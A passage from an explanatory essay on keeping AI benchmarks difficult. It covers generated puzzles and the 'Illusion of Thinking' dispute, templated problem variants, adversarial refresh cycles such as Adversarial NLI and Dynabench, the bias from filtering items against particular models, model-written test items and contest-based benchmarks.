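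The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is a clearer case. The solver must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, called a formula, holds. A typical clause has three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A random formula with few clauses per variable usually has many solutions and is easy to solve, while one with many clauses per variable usually has none, which a program can often show fairly quickly. Large random formulas change from usually solvable to usually unsolvable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and those near that point tend to be the hardest. So a test writer who raises this ratio to increase difficulty will make the problems harder up to a point and then easier again.

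Planting a solution in such a formula can make the formula even easier to solve. Any three variables have eight possible clauses, and the planted answer breaks one of them, so that one is left out. In four of the remaining seven, a given variable appears in the form that agrees with the planted answer. A solver can therefore guess each variable by counting which form is more common. Near the hard region, a variable appears about 13 times and this guess is right about 70% of the time. At 50 clauses per variable, it appears about 150 times and the guess is right about 96% of the time. Writers who know about this problem can choose the clauses so that these hints cancel out.

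The same increase in size also adds many more moves in some puzzles than in others. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives how the number of moves grows in four classic puzzles. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of *N* pieces swap places, the solution takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, so increasing *N* from 5 to 10 raises the number of moves from 35 to 120. In the Tower of Hanoi, going from 5 to 10 disks raises it from 31 to 1,023.

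### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

These puzzles were central to a 2025 dispute about what a difficulty setting measures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

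*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used these two puzzles, as well as Checker Jumping and a block-stacking puzzle, to test models that reason at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. A program checked every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to almost zero. Near the collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. The Apple researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems and had hit a limit that more reasoning wouldn't overcome.

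Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment itself had caused much of the collapse. At about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and according to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* the reply started as a joke, though some of the flaws it identified were real.

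Shojaee and colleagues then removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and kept River Crossing below six pairs. They maintained that the main result stood because the models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

That is a good answer to the claim about output limits, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse came earlier than the limits required. But it doesn't show that reasoning broke down. Suppose a model has the right method and makes each move correctly with a fixed probability.

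| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten per move | No mistakes, if 99% of moves are right | No mistakes, if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0% | 2% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its score falls from 73% to 8% as three disks are added, and half of all attempts contain a mistake by move 69. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. Cutting the error rate to a tenth delays the collapse by only about three disks.

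Real mistakes are less regular than this. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant chance of error per step fits the data poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable quantities, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of plausible ways to go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

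accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The formula agreed well with the results on most of eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts and three models, although it failed completely in one case. The two researchers offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It could also explain why DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of words, since these inaccuracies don't depend on that randomness.

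One of Apple's own experiments supports this. When the prompt contained the complete method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a further weakness, because following a method should be easier than finding one. It is a weakness, but it also suggests that adding disks tested how long a model could carry out a procedure without a mistake, and had little to do with whether it could find the procedure.

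Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is evidence that the output limit was not the main cause of the failures, though an attempt still failed if any of the 255 moves needed for eight disks was wrong. Later work showed that such errors can be controlled. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on language models that solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

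On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the size setting had almost nothing to do with the difficulty. Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take only one trick, in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is over. For 100 pairs, that takes 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the trick doesn't work and few sequences of moves are safe.

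### Does a higher setting test reasoning?

A higher setting is a better test of reasoning if it forces the solver to change its method, as the smaller boat does. If the old method still works and only takes longer, the setting mostly tests accuracy over many steps. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* describes its problems as more tedious at higher settings, not more difficult. In one task, models had to count how often given words occur in a paragraph. With one word and a short paragraph, DeepSeek-R1 got 95% of the problems right at least once in five attempts. With six words and a longer paragraph, it got 35%, while OpenAI's o1 still got 95%. But o1 fell below 40% when the paragraphs had at least 2,000 words and it had to count three or more different words.

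The result also depends on which tools the model may use. A model with access to code can write a ten-line program that prints the moves, so 15 disks are hardly harder for it than five. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to study the reasoning itself, and compared this to a mathematics exam without a calculator. That is a legitimate choice for a test of unaided reasoning, but the result is a poor guide to what a model can do at work, where it would normally have tools.

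Testers can find out what a setting measures by changing one condition at a time. They can provide the method, allow code, raise the reasoning limit or split the task into steps, and see which change restores the score. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, forbids tools, and asks for the position after every move. Testers can then tell a wrong move from a right move that the model recorded incorrectly.

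Not all researchers separate these causes. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine generated puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain level of complexity. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually, so a sudden drop suggests shallow pattern matching. But their paper also includes a formula for accuracy when the chance of error is the same at every step, and for a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, that formula alone produces a sudden drop. The results are evidence that these models had limits on such puzzles, but the sudden drop doesn't show why.

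### The same problem with new numbers

A tester can also keep the difficulty the same and change only the details. GSM-Symbolic made this idea well known in 2024 by putting new values into the school problems of GSM8K. Models of the time scored lower on the new versions. RV-Bench does the same with harder material. It has 230 templates and makes five questions from each, for a total of 1,150. Half the templates come from the MATH benchmark and half from LeetCode, a programming practice website whose tasks the researchers rewrote as mathematics questions.

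| Model and source of the templates | Original problem right | New versions right | All five new versions right | All five, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, MATH | 97% | 93% | 83% | 68% |
| o3-mini, LeetCode | 83% | 78% | 62% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH | 100% | 93% | 85% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1, LeetCode | 80% | 72% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 83% | 77% | 57% | 27% |
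| GPT-4o, LeetCode | 62% | 50% | 20% | 3% |

All 33 models in the published ranking did worse on the new versions than on the originals, for both sources. Hong and colleagues attribute this largely to contamination and to a poor grasp of the underlying pattern. But they argue that models are unlikely to have seen the LeetCode tasks in their rewritten form, and scores on those tasks fell at least as much. Another possible reason is that people choose convenient numbers. The original triangle has sides of 10, 24 and 26, while the longest side of a random one usually isn't a whole number. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of each template by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors, so convenient numbers probably explain only part of the drop.

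The last two columns are more useful for judging how much a generator adds. A model tends to get all five versions of a problem right or several of them wrong, because it either knows how to handle the template or doesn't. If its mistakes were spread at random over the questions, it would rarely get all five right. The 1,150 questions therefore provide much less information than 1,150 unrelated questions would, and generating a thousand more versions of each problem would hardly help. A tester who wants a more precise score needs people to write more templates.

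Models sometimes find one version of a problem much harder than another for no obvious reason. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a template in which a girl called Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is *M* + 1, since Alice is a sister too. GPT-4 answered four versions, 60 times each for every style of prompt. It was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another, though only the numbers had changed. The models did not have this trouble with control questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer, so they could read the problem and do the sum. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did better on average, but their results still varied widely between versions.

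A program can also change the words of a problem. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The program rewrites the language in a different spelling, so that a model can't simply translate it. The new spelling has to keep the patterns that the solver must find. In one Turkish puzzle, for example, an ending meaning "without" appears as *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel of the word before it. Swapping vowels freely would destroy that pattern, so experts wrote a separate set of permitted changes for each puzzle.

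The benchmark has 6,995 small questions, drawn from the original puzzles and up to six rewritten versions of each. The best models scored about 59% on the originals and at most 48% on the rewritten versions. The top model, GPT-5, got 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Some of the drop on rewritten puzzles may come from the strange spelling alone, so the researchers tested 172 people, giving each either an original or a rewritten puzzle. People's performance was 5.7% lower on the rewritten puzzles, a smaller drop than the models', but the trial used only six fairly easy puzzles.

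The published scores on these benchmarks are for models released in 2025 or earlier. Models caught up quickly on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, so a low score from 2025 is weak evidence that the same problems are still hard for the best models of late 2026.

### Generators as practice material

The code that makes a test can also train a model to pass it. In reinforcement learning, the generator supplies a problem, the model makes several attempts, and the checker marks each as right or wrong. The training program then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because the problems never repeat, the model can't rely on memorised answers. It has to learn something that works across the whole template, which makes new problems from that template easier for it. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this if developers have the generator or can write a similar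 one. This may be one reason templated benchmarks weren't clearly less saturated than others in the study of 60 benchmarks.

*OMEGA* examined how far the training helps with other kinds of problem. The researchers trained small Qwen models, with 7 billion parameters, on problems from its generators. In Ai2's account of the results, Dziri (2025) reports an average gain of 38 percentage points on new problems of the same kind and level, and 19 points on moderately harder ones. In some logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to more than 80%. But training on the first four levels of difficulty brought little improvement on the fifth.

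The gains mostly disappeared when a problem needed a different approach. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can form from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do by going through the cases one at a time. In the matching test problem, it has to count the words of length *n* it can form from *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases doesn't work for a general *n*, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. On problems that needed a new idea like this, the models typically scored close to zero even after training. They also made little progress on problems that combined two skills they had practised separately.

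Even the 38-point gain may not come entirely from learning from these problems. Dziri mentions another study in which Qwen models improved by more than 10 points with random rewards, apparently because training brought out habits the models already had.

The evidence from 2026 also suggests that training on one type of problem can greatly improve a model's results, but mostly on similar problems. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems about Alice's family, and it went from almost no correct answers to strong results on all the versions. Cognizant's tiny model, trained only on ARC puzzles, did far worse on the second version of the ARC test than on the first.

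All of these models were small, and each practised only one or a few families of problems. A large developer can train a model on thousands of generators at once, which might teach it general habits, such as checking its work or trying small cases first. GPT-6 Astra's success with games it hadn't seen is compatible with that, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what it practised on. If broad practice does carry over to new families, training on generators will use up test problems faster than the generators supply them. Otherwise, a test writer can still defeat a model by inventing a new template.

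### Where generators are most useful

Errors are easier to fix in a generator than in a set of questions written by experts. A mistake in a generator can spoil thousands of questions, as the impossible River Crossing puzzles showed, while an expert's mistake spoils only one. But one correction to the code repairs them all, and the tester can then produce a new set with almost no extra work. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts had to go through the questions one by one. A generator also suits tests that many people take or that testers repeat often, since each run can use questions that nobody has seen.

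New versions of a problem are particularly good at exposing memorised answers. RV-Bench counts the templates for which a model solves the original problem but fails at least four of the five new versions. For o3-mini, these made up 6% of the templates from MATH and 6% of those from LeetCode. For the older Mixtral model, the figures were 17% and 20%. Anyone looking for leaked problems should check these first, although a model could also fail the new versions because their numbers are awkward to work with.

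To tell a leak from other causes, the tester needs original puzzles that the model can't have seen. Khouja and colleagues had access to the Linguistics Olympiad's 2025 puzzles before publication and rewrote them in the same way, and scores fell again. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, so at least part of the drop must have come from no longer being able to draw on languages they already knew.

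## Does refreshing a test against the latest models keep it hard?

A program that generates problems keeps using the same templates as models improve, but human writers can adapt. They look for problems that one of the best current models gets wrong, other people check the answers, and the organisers build a new test from the confirmed failures. When a better model comes out, the writers test their problems against that one in the next round.

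Adversarial selection means keeping only the items that a model fails. Humanity's Last Exam did this once, before its release, while a refresh cycle does it in every round. The new items are bound to be hard for the model that the writers tested them on, at least on the attempt used for selection. They may be much easier for other models, or hard for the wrong reasons.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

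Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran such a cycle in *Adversarial NLI*. It covers natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name is definitely correct, but the model answered "neither".

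Online workers received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement that fitted that answer but fooled the model. They saw the model's reply at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. When the model was wrong, two other workers checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement. Only confirmed failures went into the test. The researchers used most of the other material to train the next model.

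The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and versions of the stronger RoBERTa in the second and third. Both are small language models, from 2018 and 2019. The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, so the fairest comparison between rounds uses only the items based on Wikipedia.

| Round | Statements the model seemed to get wrong | Confirmed by checkers | Share confirmed | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed failure |
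|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 47% | 7.4 | 337 |

The later tests were harder. A RoBERTa model trained on the material from all three rounds scored 73.8% on the first test, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third, where guessing would give 33%. But the writers needed about twice as many tries, and checkers rejected more than half of the apparent failures in the last two rounds. Refreshing a test against a stronger model therefore takes more work, because the model makes fewer mistakes and more of its apparent mistakes are really the writer's.

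### Dynabench and its promise

Facebook AI built the Dynabench platform in 2020 to run such cycles continuously. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform's first four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a text, judging whether a review is positive, and detecting hate speech. The NLI task began with the three existing rounds and added a fourth. For hate speech, trained analysts wrote the items over four rounds. The model's error rate fell from round to round, and the last model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

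Kiela and colleagues report that an item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary NLI datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, but thought the items might be a bargain if they lasted longer. They also cite an earlier question-answering project in which writers needed more time per valid item when the model was stronger, and people did worse on the resulting questions. So a refresh can make a test harder for people as well as for models.

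The public claims were more ambitious. Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) announced "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate". *Dynatask* (2022) presented a framework for setting up new tasks on Dynabench. The project then moved to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, according to the notice on Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code page. In November 2024, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* page still listed a sustainable funding model among the group's objectives. In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still named Dynabench as the platform behind its work.

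So Dynabench continued after its first owner's involvement ended, but it didn't eliminate saturation. Refreshing a test requires writers and checkers for as long as the updates continue, while an ordinary benchmark needs little upkeep once it is finished. Refreshing a test also doesn't guarantee that its scores will separate the leading models. In the study of 60 benchmarks described earlier, the regularly updated LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99.

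### Why progress can stall after three rounds

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines mathematically whether a cycle like this can keep improving models. In the basic design, developers start with a broad collection of examples and train a model that gets at most a share ε of them wrong. Writers find all of its mistakes. The developers then mix the original examples with the mistakes, train another model on the mixture, and repeat. At the end, the models vote on every answer.

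If ε were zero, each model would avoid every mistake made by the models before it. No two models would be wrong about the same example, so a majority vote among any three of them would always be right.

When ε is above zero, the models share some mistakes, but not many. Suppose the starting collection represents all the examples that matter, and every mixture has equal parts. The first model is wrong on a share ε of all examples, and these mistakes form half of the second collection. The second model may be wrong on a share ε of that collection, so it can be wrong on at most 2ε of the first model's mistakes. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all examples. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. A vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so it fails on at most

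2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

of all examples. If ε is 1%, that is 0.11%, about a ninth of a single model's error.

More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds from three up, there are cases in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of the examples, however the developers weight the mixture or the votes. They attribute this to later models forgetting what earlier ones had learned. For example, if a mixture has more than 1/ε equal parts, a model can get one whole part wrong and still have an error below ε.

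This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often it occurs. The researchers therefore simulated the cycle on an image dataset and a natural language inference dataset, using only examples that at least one model was known to get right. The average error of the vote levelled off above zero on both, across 100 runs on the images and 50 on the inference data. On the images, runs tended to stay about as good or bad as they started, so running the cycle longer made little difference.

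Wrong or disputed answers make the problem worse. Suppose 4% of a set of yes-or-no questions have random answers in the key. Any model will get about half of those wrong, or 2% of the set. If it also gets 1% of the other questions wrong, about two thirds of its mistakes are on the questions with random answers. If a new collection is half original questions and half questions the model got wrong, about 36% of it will have random answers, up from 4%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of questions with random answers exceeds ε, such questions come to make up a substantial part of the collection for a number of rounds.

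They also found a hierarchical design that lowers the error from the order of ε² to the order of ε³. The developers run a three-round cycle and combine its models by vote. They add the combined model's mistakes to the starting collection and run another three-round cycle, then do the same once more and let the three combined models vote. The researchers prove that this design can't guarantee an error of order ε⁴, the square of the earlier result. The design takes nine rounds of writing instead of three, and the organisers can't run the cycles side by side because each one needs the mistakes from the last.

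### A better model or a better test?

The theory makes some generous assumptions. It ignores the limits of small samples and assumes that writers find every kind of mistake in the right proportion. Real writers would do worse, which strengthens the negative results. Except in the part on random answers, the theory also assumes that a perfect model exists. In other ways it is narrower than practice. It covers only questions with a fixed set of answers, evaluates a vote among successive models, and assumes that developers train on exactly the collection that the writers supply.

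More importantly, Shirali and colleagues define success as training better models, and a test can stay useful when training stalls. If the models keep making mistakes, writers can still collect failures, and the next round may separate one company's model from another's. Training that removed every mistake would be a complete success, but it would leave the test useless. The three-round result therefore doesn't limit how many times organisers can refresh a test. The result about random answers applies to tests much more directly, because it comes from collecting failures, whether or not anyone trains on them.

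Even for training, more than three rounds can help in practice. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected NLI data on ten paragraphs over 20 rounds, with 550 new statements in each round. One group of writers worked without a model, another attacked the same model throughout, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after each round. On a test that experts wrote without a model, training on the first group's statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, models trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the first group's. These results don't contradict the theory, because it shows only that progress can stall and it concerns a vote among models.

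The third group, which attacked the improving model, fooled it less and less often, while the second group's success rate stayed roughly constant. This finding is more relevant to someone who wants test items. Slightly fewer of the third group's statements also passed the check, 6,911 of 11,000 compared with 7,684 of 11,000 from the ordinary writers.

### Items chosen against one model

A test made from one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose writers produce 1,000 sound candidate items, and models A and B each solve 80% of them. Both models solve 700 items, only A solves another 100, only B solves another 100, and neither solves the last 100.

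| Items that the organisers keep | Number of items | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Items that A fails | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| Items that at least one model fails | 300 | 33% | 33% |
| Items that both models fail | 100 | 0% | 0% |

If the organisers keep only the problems A fails, B leads by 50 points, even though the two models are equally good. The same effect appeared in Adversarial NLI. After BERT and RoBERTa had both trained on the first round's data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 68.7% to 44.2% on the first test, which was written to fool BERT. RoBERTa then lost to BERT by 19.3% to 32.6% on the second test, where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa instead.

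Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias more systematically. They used a program to remove the easy items from four existing datasets, rather than asking people to write new ones, with each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Almost every model fell in the ranking when it was the filter, usually by several places, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models.

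The obvious remedy is to use several filter models and treat them alike, as in the last two rows of the table. This works only if the filters differ enough from one another. Nie and colleagues used several models in their second and third rounds, but all were versions of RoBERTa, so the items still put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. The fourth round on Dynabench used two models with different designs.

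Filtering with several models doesn't remove the bias against older models, however. Suppose a third model, C, also solves 80% of the candidates but makes some different mistakes. C will score above zero on the items that A and B both fail, so it will seem better than them, although it isn't. Each refresh therefore favours new models over those the writers have already tried to defeat.

Chance can produce the same impression without any new model. Suppose A always solves 600 of the candidates and solves the other 400 half the time, which again makes 80% on average. On a single attempt it will fail about 200 items, which become the test. On a second run, A will solve about half of these, so its score will rise from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't improved. Organisers should therefore score the model on a fresh attempt, never on the one used to select the items.

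### Comparing one round with the next

A score of 50% on this year's test may be better than 73% on last year's. Kiela and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to wider use of refreshed tests. They point out that machine translation researchers already accept that scores from different years of their annual contest aren't comparable. But a reader who wants to know how far models have advanced needs some way to compare scores across years.

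Organisers can compare the difficulty of an old test and its replacement by putting the same anchor items in both. Suppose an old model scores 73% on both the old test and the anchors, while a new model scores 50% on the new test and 88% on the anchors. If all items have a slope of 2 on the item response curve, and the anchors are equally difficult, the old model's ability is 0.5 units above the anchors' difficulty and the new model's is 1 unit above it. The new model is therefore 0.5 units stronger. It solves half the new items, so their difficulty must match its ability, which makes them 1 unit harder than the anchors.

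The anchors must not come from either model's failures, or they will carry the same bias as the rest of the test. They also become too easy as models improve. A model three units above them would solve 99.8%, making it almost impossible to distinguish from a slightly stronger one. Organisers can replace the anchors a few at a time, but each replacement adds some error to the comparison.

Test makers can also run old models on the new items. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a service in which developers submit the model itself and the platform tests it. The new items will still be biased against any old model used to filter them. A company may also not want to hand over its best model or keep an old one available.

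### Drift towards quirks

Repeated selection can also change what a test measures. Suppose that 1% of the candidate items contain odd wording that always makes the model fail, and that the model fails only 2% of the rest. The odd wording will account for about a third of the failures. Writers paid a bonus for each failure may then start using it on purpose. Training on these items may remove that weakness, but the writers will look for another one, and the test may end up consisting mostly of odd questions.

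Nie and colleagues had linguists classify 500 items from each round. Reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38% of the first round's items and 32% of the second's, but in well under 20% of the third's. The share of items that depended on the meanings of particular words roughly doubled. The new sources of passages probably caused part of this change. The researchers also saw it as a sign of progress, since writers had to find harder kinds of inference. Still, a model's scores on the first and third rounds measure somewhat different abilities.

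Phang and colleagues found a less welcome kind of drift, towards disputed questions. Five people had labelled each question in their two NLI datasets, and stronger filters left a larger share of questions on which the five had disagreed. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The scores were then so close together that a few disputed questions could change the ranking. Using several filter models wouldn't solve this, because filtering with any of them left a larger share of questions with low agreement. The researchers suggest collecting more human judgements on such questions and testing whether models can predict how people's opinions divide.

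An unfiltered control helps organisers notice drift and filter bias. They set aside a random sample of the candidate items before any model sees them, check the answers, and report scores on this sample next to the main results. In the example with 1,000 items, A and B would both score about 80% on the control. Organisers could also see whether a new model had lost abilities that the hard items no longer test. Kiela and colleagues similarly recommend testing models on all earlier rounds and on good static tests, perhaps with less weight on the older ones. The control will become too easy in time, but it takes little work to keep.

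### Replacing every task

The organisers of a benchmark can also refresh it one task at a time. BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, is a collection of 23 tasks that range from logic to sarcasm. Akhtar and colleagues described it as resistant to saturation, but Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the latest models scored above 90% on it. They replaced each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill.

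Some of the old questions were easy because they allowed shortcuts. Eight tasks had only two possible answers, and in a shape-recognition task, a drawing with three line commands was always a triangle. The new tasks have longer texts, more steps and fewer shortcuts. For example, a model used to have to close a series of brackets, and now has to find the first mistake in someone else's attempt to close them. It also used to sort words alphabetically, and now may have to sort them using an alphabet with two letters swapped.

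The researchers tried each task on two of Google's models, one of them built for long reasoning, and revised it until both scored below 70%. Making the questions longer didn't always work. One old task asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. When the researchers added many more clauses, the model still did well because it treated the expression as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements in words or mathematics that the model had to judge first.

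This kind of selection biases a test less than keeping only the individual questions that models get wrong. Once a task is hard enough, the questions that the two models answer correctly stay in it, so neither model starts with a score of zero. Some bias against them is still likely, because the researchers would have left a task unchanged if it was already hard for Google's models, even if other companies' models did well on it.

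At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means over the tasks, which weight the worst results heavily. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Kazemi and colleagues also report best accuracies of 23.9% and 54.2%, which appear to be ordinary averages. All these scores are from early 2025, before GPT-5. They show how much harder the replacement was than the original, but not how hard it is for the best models of late 2026.

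The refresh came a little over two years after the original, and 20 researchers had to redesign 23 tasks for it. It restored a wide range of scores, as a refresh should. But the method works only as long as people can think of a harder task that still tests the same skill.

### Can models write the items themselves?

Language models could make refreshing much cheaper if they wrote the items. A model can write a question that it can't answer, because writing is often easier than solving. For example, it can take a working program, introduce an error and record where it is. Another copy of the model, which sees only the altered program, may fail to find the error. This is a planted solution, like those in generated puzzles. The writer can also take much longer than the solver, use tools that the solver doesn't have, or produce thousands of drafts and keep the few that prove difficult.

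When the model can't build a known answer into a question, someone has to check the answer, and checking soon becomes most of the work. As with questions written by experts, the better the solver, the larger the share of its failures that come from wrong answers in the key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 model-written questions have wrong answers in the key, and the solver fails all of those but only 1% of the rest. Only nine of its 109 failures are then usable. If an expert needs an hour to check each failure, each usable question takes about 12 hours of checking, while writing the questions takes almost no effort.

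A model can also do the checking when the answer is easy to verify by machine, as with the error planted in a program. In other cases, the writer, the solver and the checker may share a blind spot, particularly if they are versions of the same model. Take the trick question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A model that recommends walking might put "walk" in the answer key. A similar model would give the same answer and pass, and the organisers would discard the question as too easy, although both models were wrong. A solver that correctly answered "drive" would be marked wrong. More often, a model with this blind spot would never write the question, because it would miss the trap. Phang and colleagues warned in 2021 that heavier use of models in writing tests could create a harmful feedback loop.

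In *Finding Unsaturated Evals*, Gao (2026) asked models to write complete code for a text-only test that GPT-5 fails even when it can run programs. Many human experts must be able to pass the test with the same information, time and tools, and it can't rely on a person's identity or body. Gao lists Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Meta's Muse as all failing to produce such a test. Gao also reports that a coding version of GPT-5.4 couldn't do it reliably with almost an hour to think.

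Gao describes the task as writing a test that the model writing it can't solve, but the prompt names GPT-5 as the model to defeat. Most of the models writing tests were newer than GPT-5, which should have made the task easier. The requirement about human experts is probably the difficult part. A model could easily write a problem that involves factoring a 600-digit number, but both GPT-5 and the experts would fail it. To meet both requirements, the model has to find problems where people still do better than GPT-5, without being able to test its ideas on people. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether models can write hard items in general, since many useful items are hard for people too.

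The evidence is also informal. Gao gives each model a score of 0 out of 1 on this prompt, but doesn't explain how he judged the answers or say whether any experts attempted the proposed tests. He adds a prompt to his collection when a leading model fails it, and he singled this one out because no model had passed. This is adversarial selection again, so some of the apparent difficulty may be chance, and the models might do better on a fresh set of attempts. To find out how well models write tests, researchers would need experts to check a random sample of the items. They would then need to report what share of the items are valid and, separately, what share of the valid items a strong model fails.

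## Can new contests, events and unsolved problems supply the items?

Test makers don't have to write every problem themselves. They can use the new questions examiners set for contests each year, questions about future events, and the thousands of problems mathematicians haven't solved. They can also use engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program, where a better answer may always exist. These sources differ in how many items they supply, how reliably people can mark the answers, and whether results are comparable from year to year.

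### Contest questions with a date

A model whose training data end before a contest takes place can't have been trained on that contest's problems. Three well-known benchmarks rely on this. LiveBench, which started in 2024, takes questions from recent contests, research papers, news articles and datasets, and its organisers planned to replace the whole set about every six months. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place.

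Dates also help expose leaks. LiveCodeBench sorted scores by the month each problem appeared and found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, which suggested that it had trained on the older ones. But a recent date doesn't guarantee a new problem, because examiners reuse ideas. Soon after the 2025 AIME, the American school competition, researchers found questions on the internet that were very similar to some of those in the exam.

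Marking is easy, since an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can run submitted code against test cases. The number of questions is a bigger difficulty. The AIME has two papers of 15 problems a year. If a model gets 90% of the 30 problems right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) ≈ 0.055

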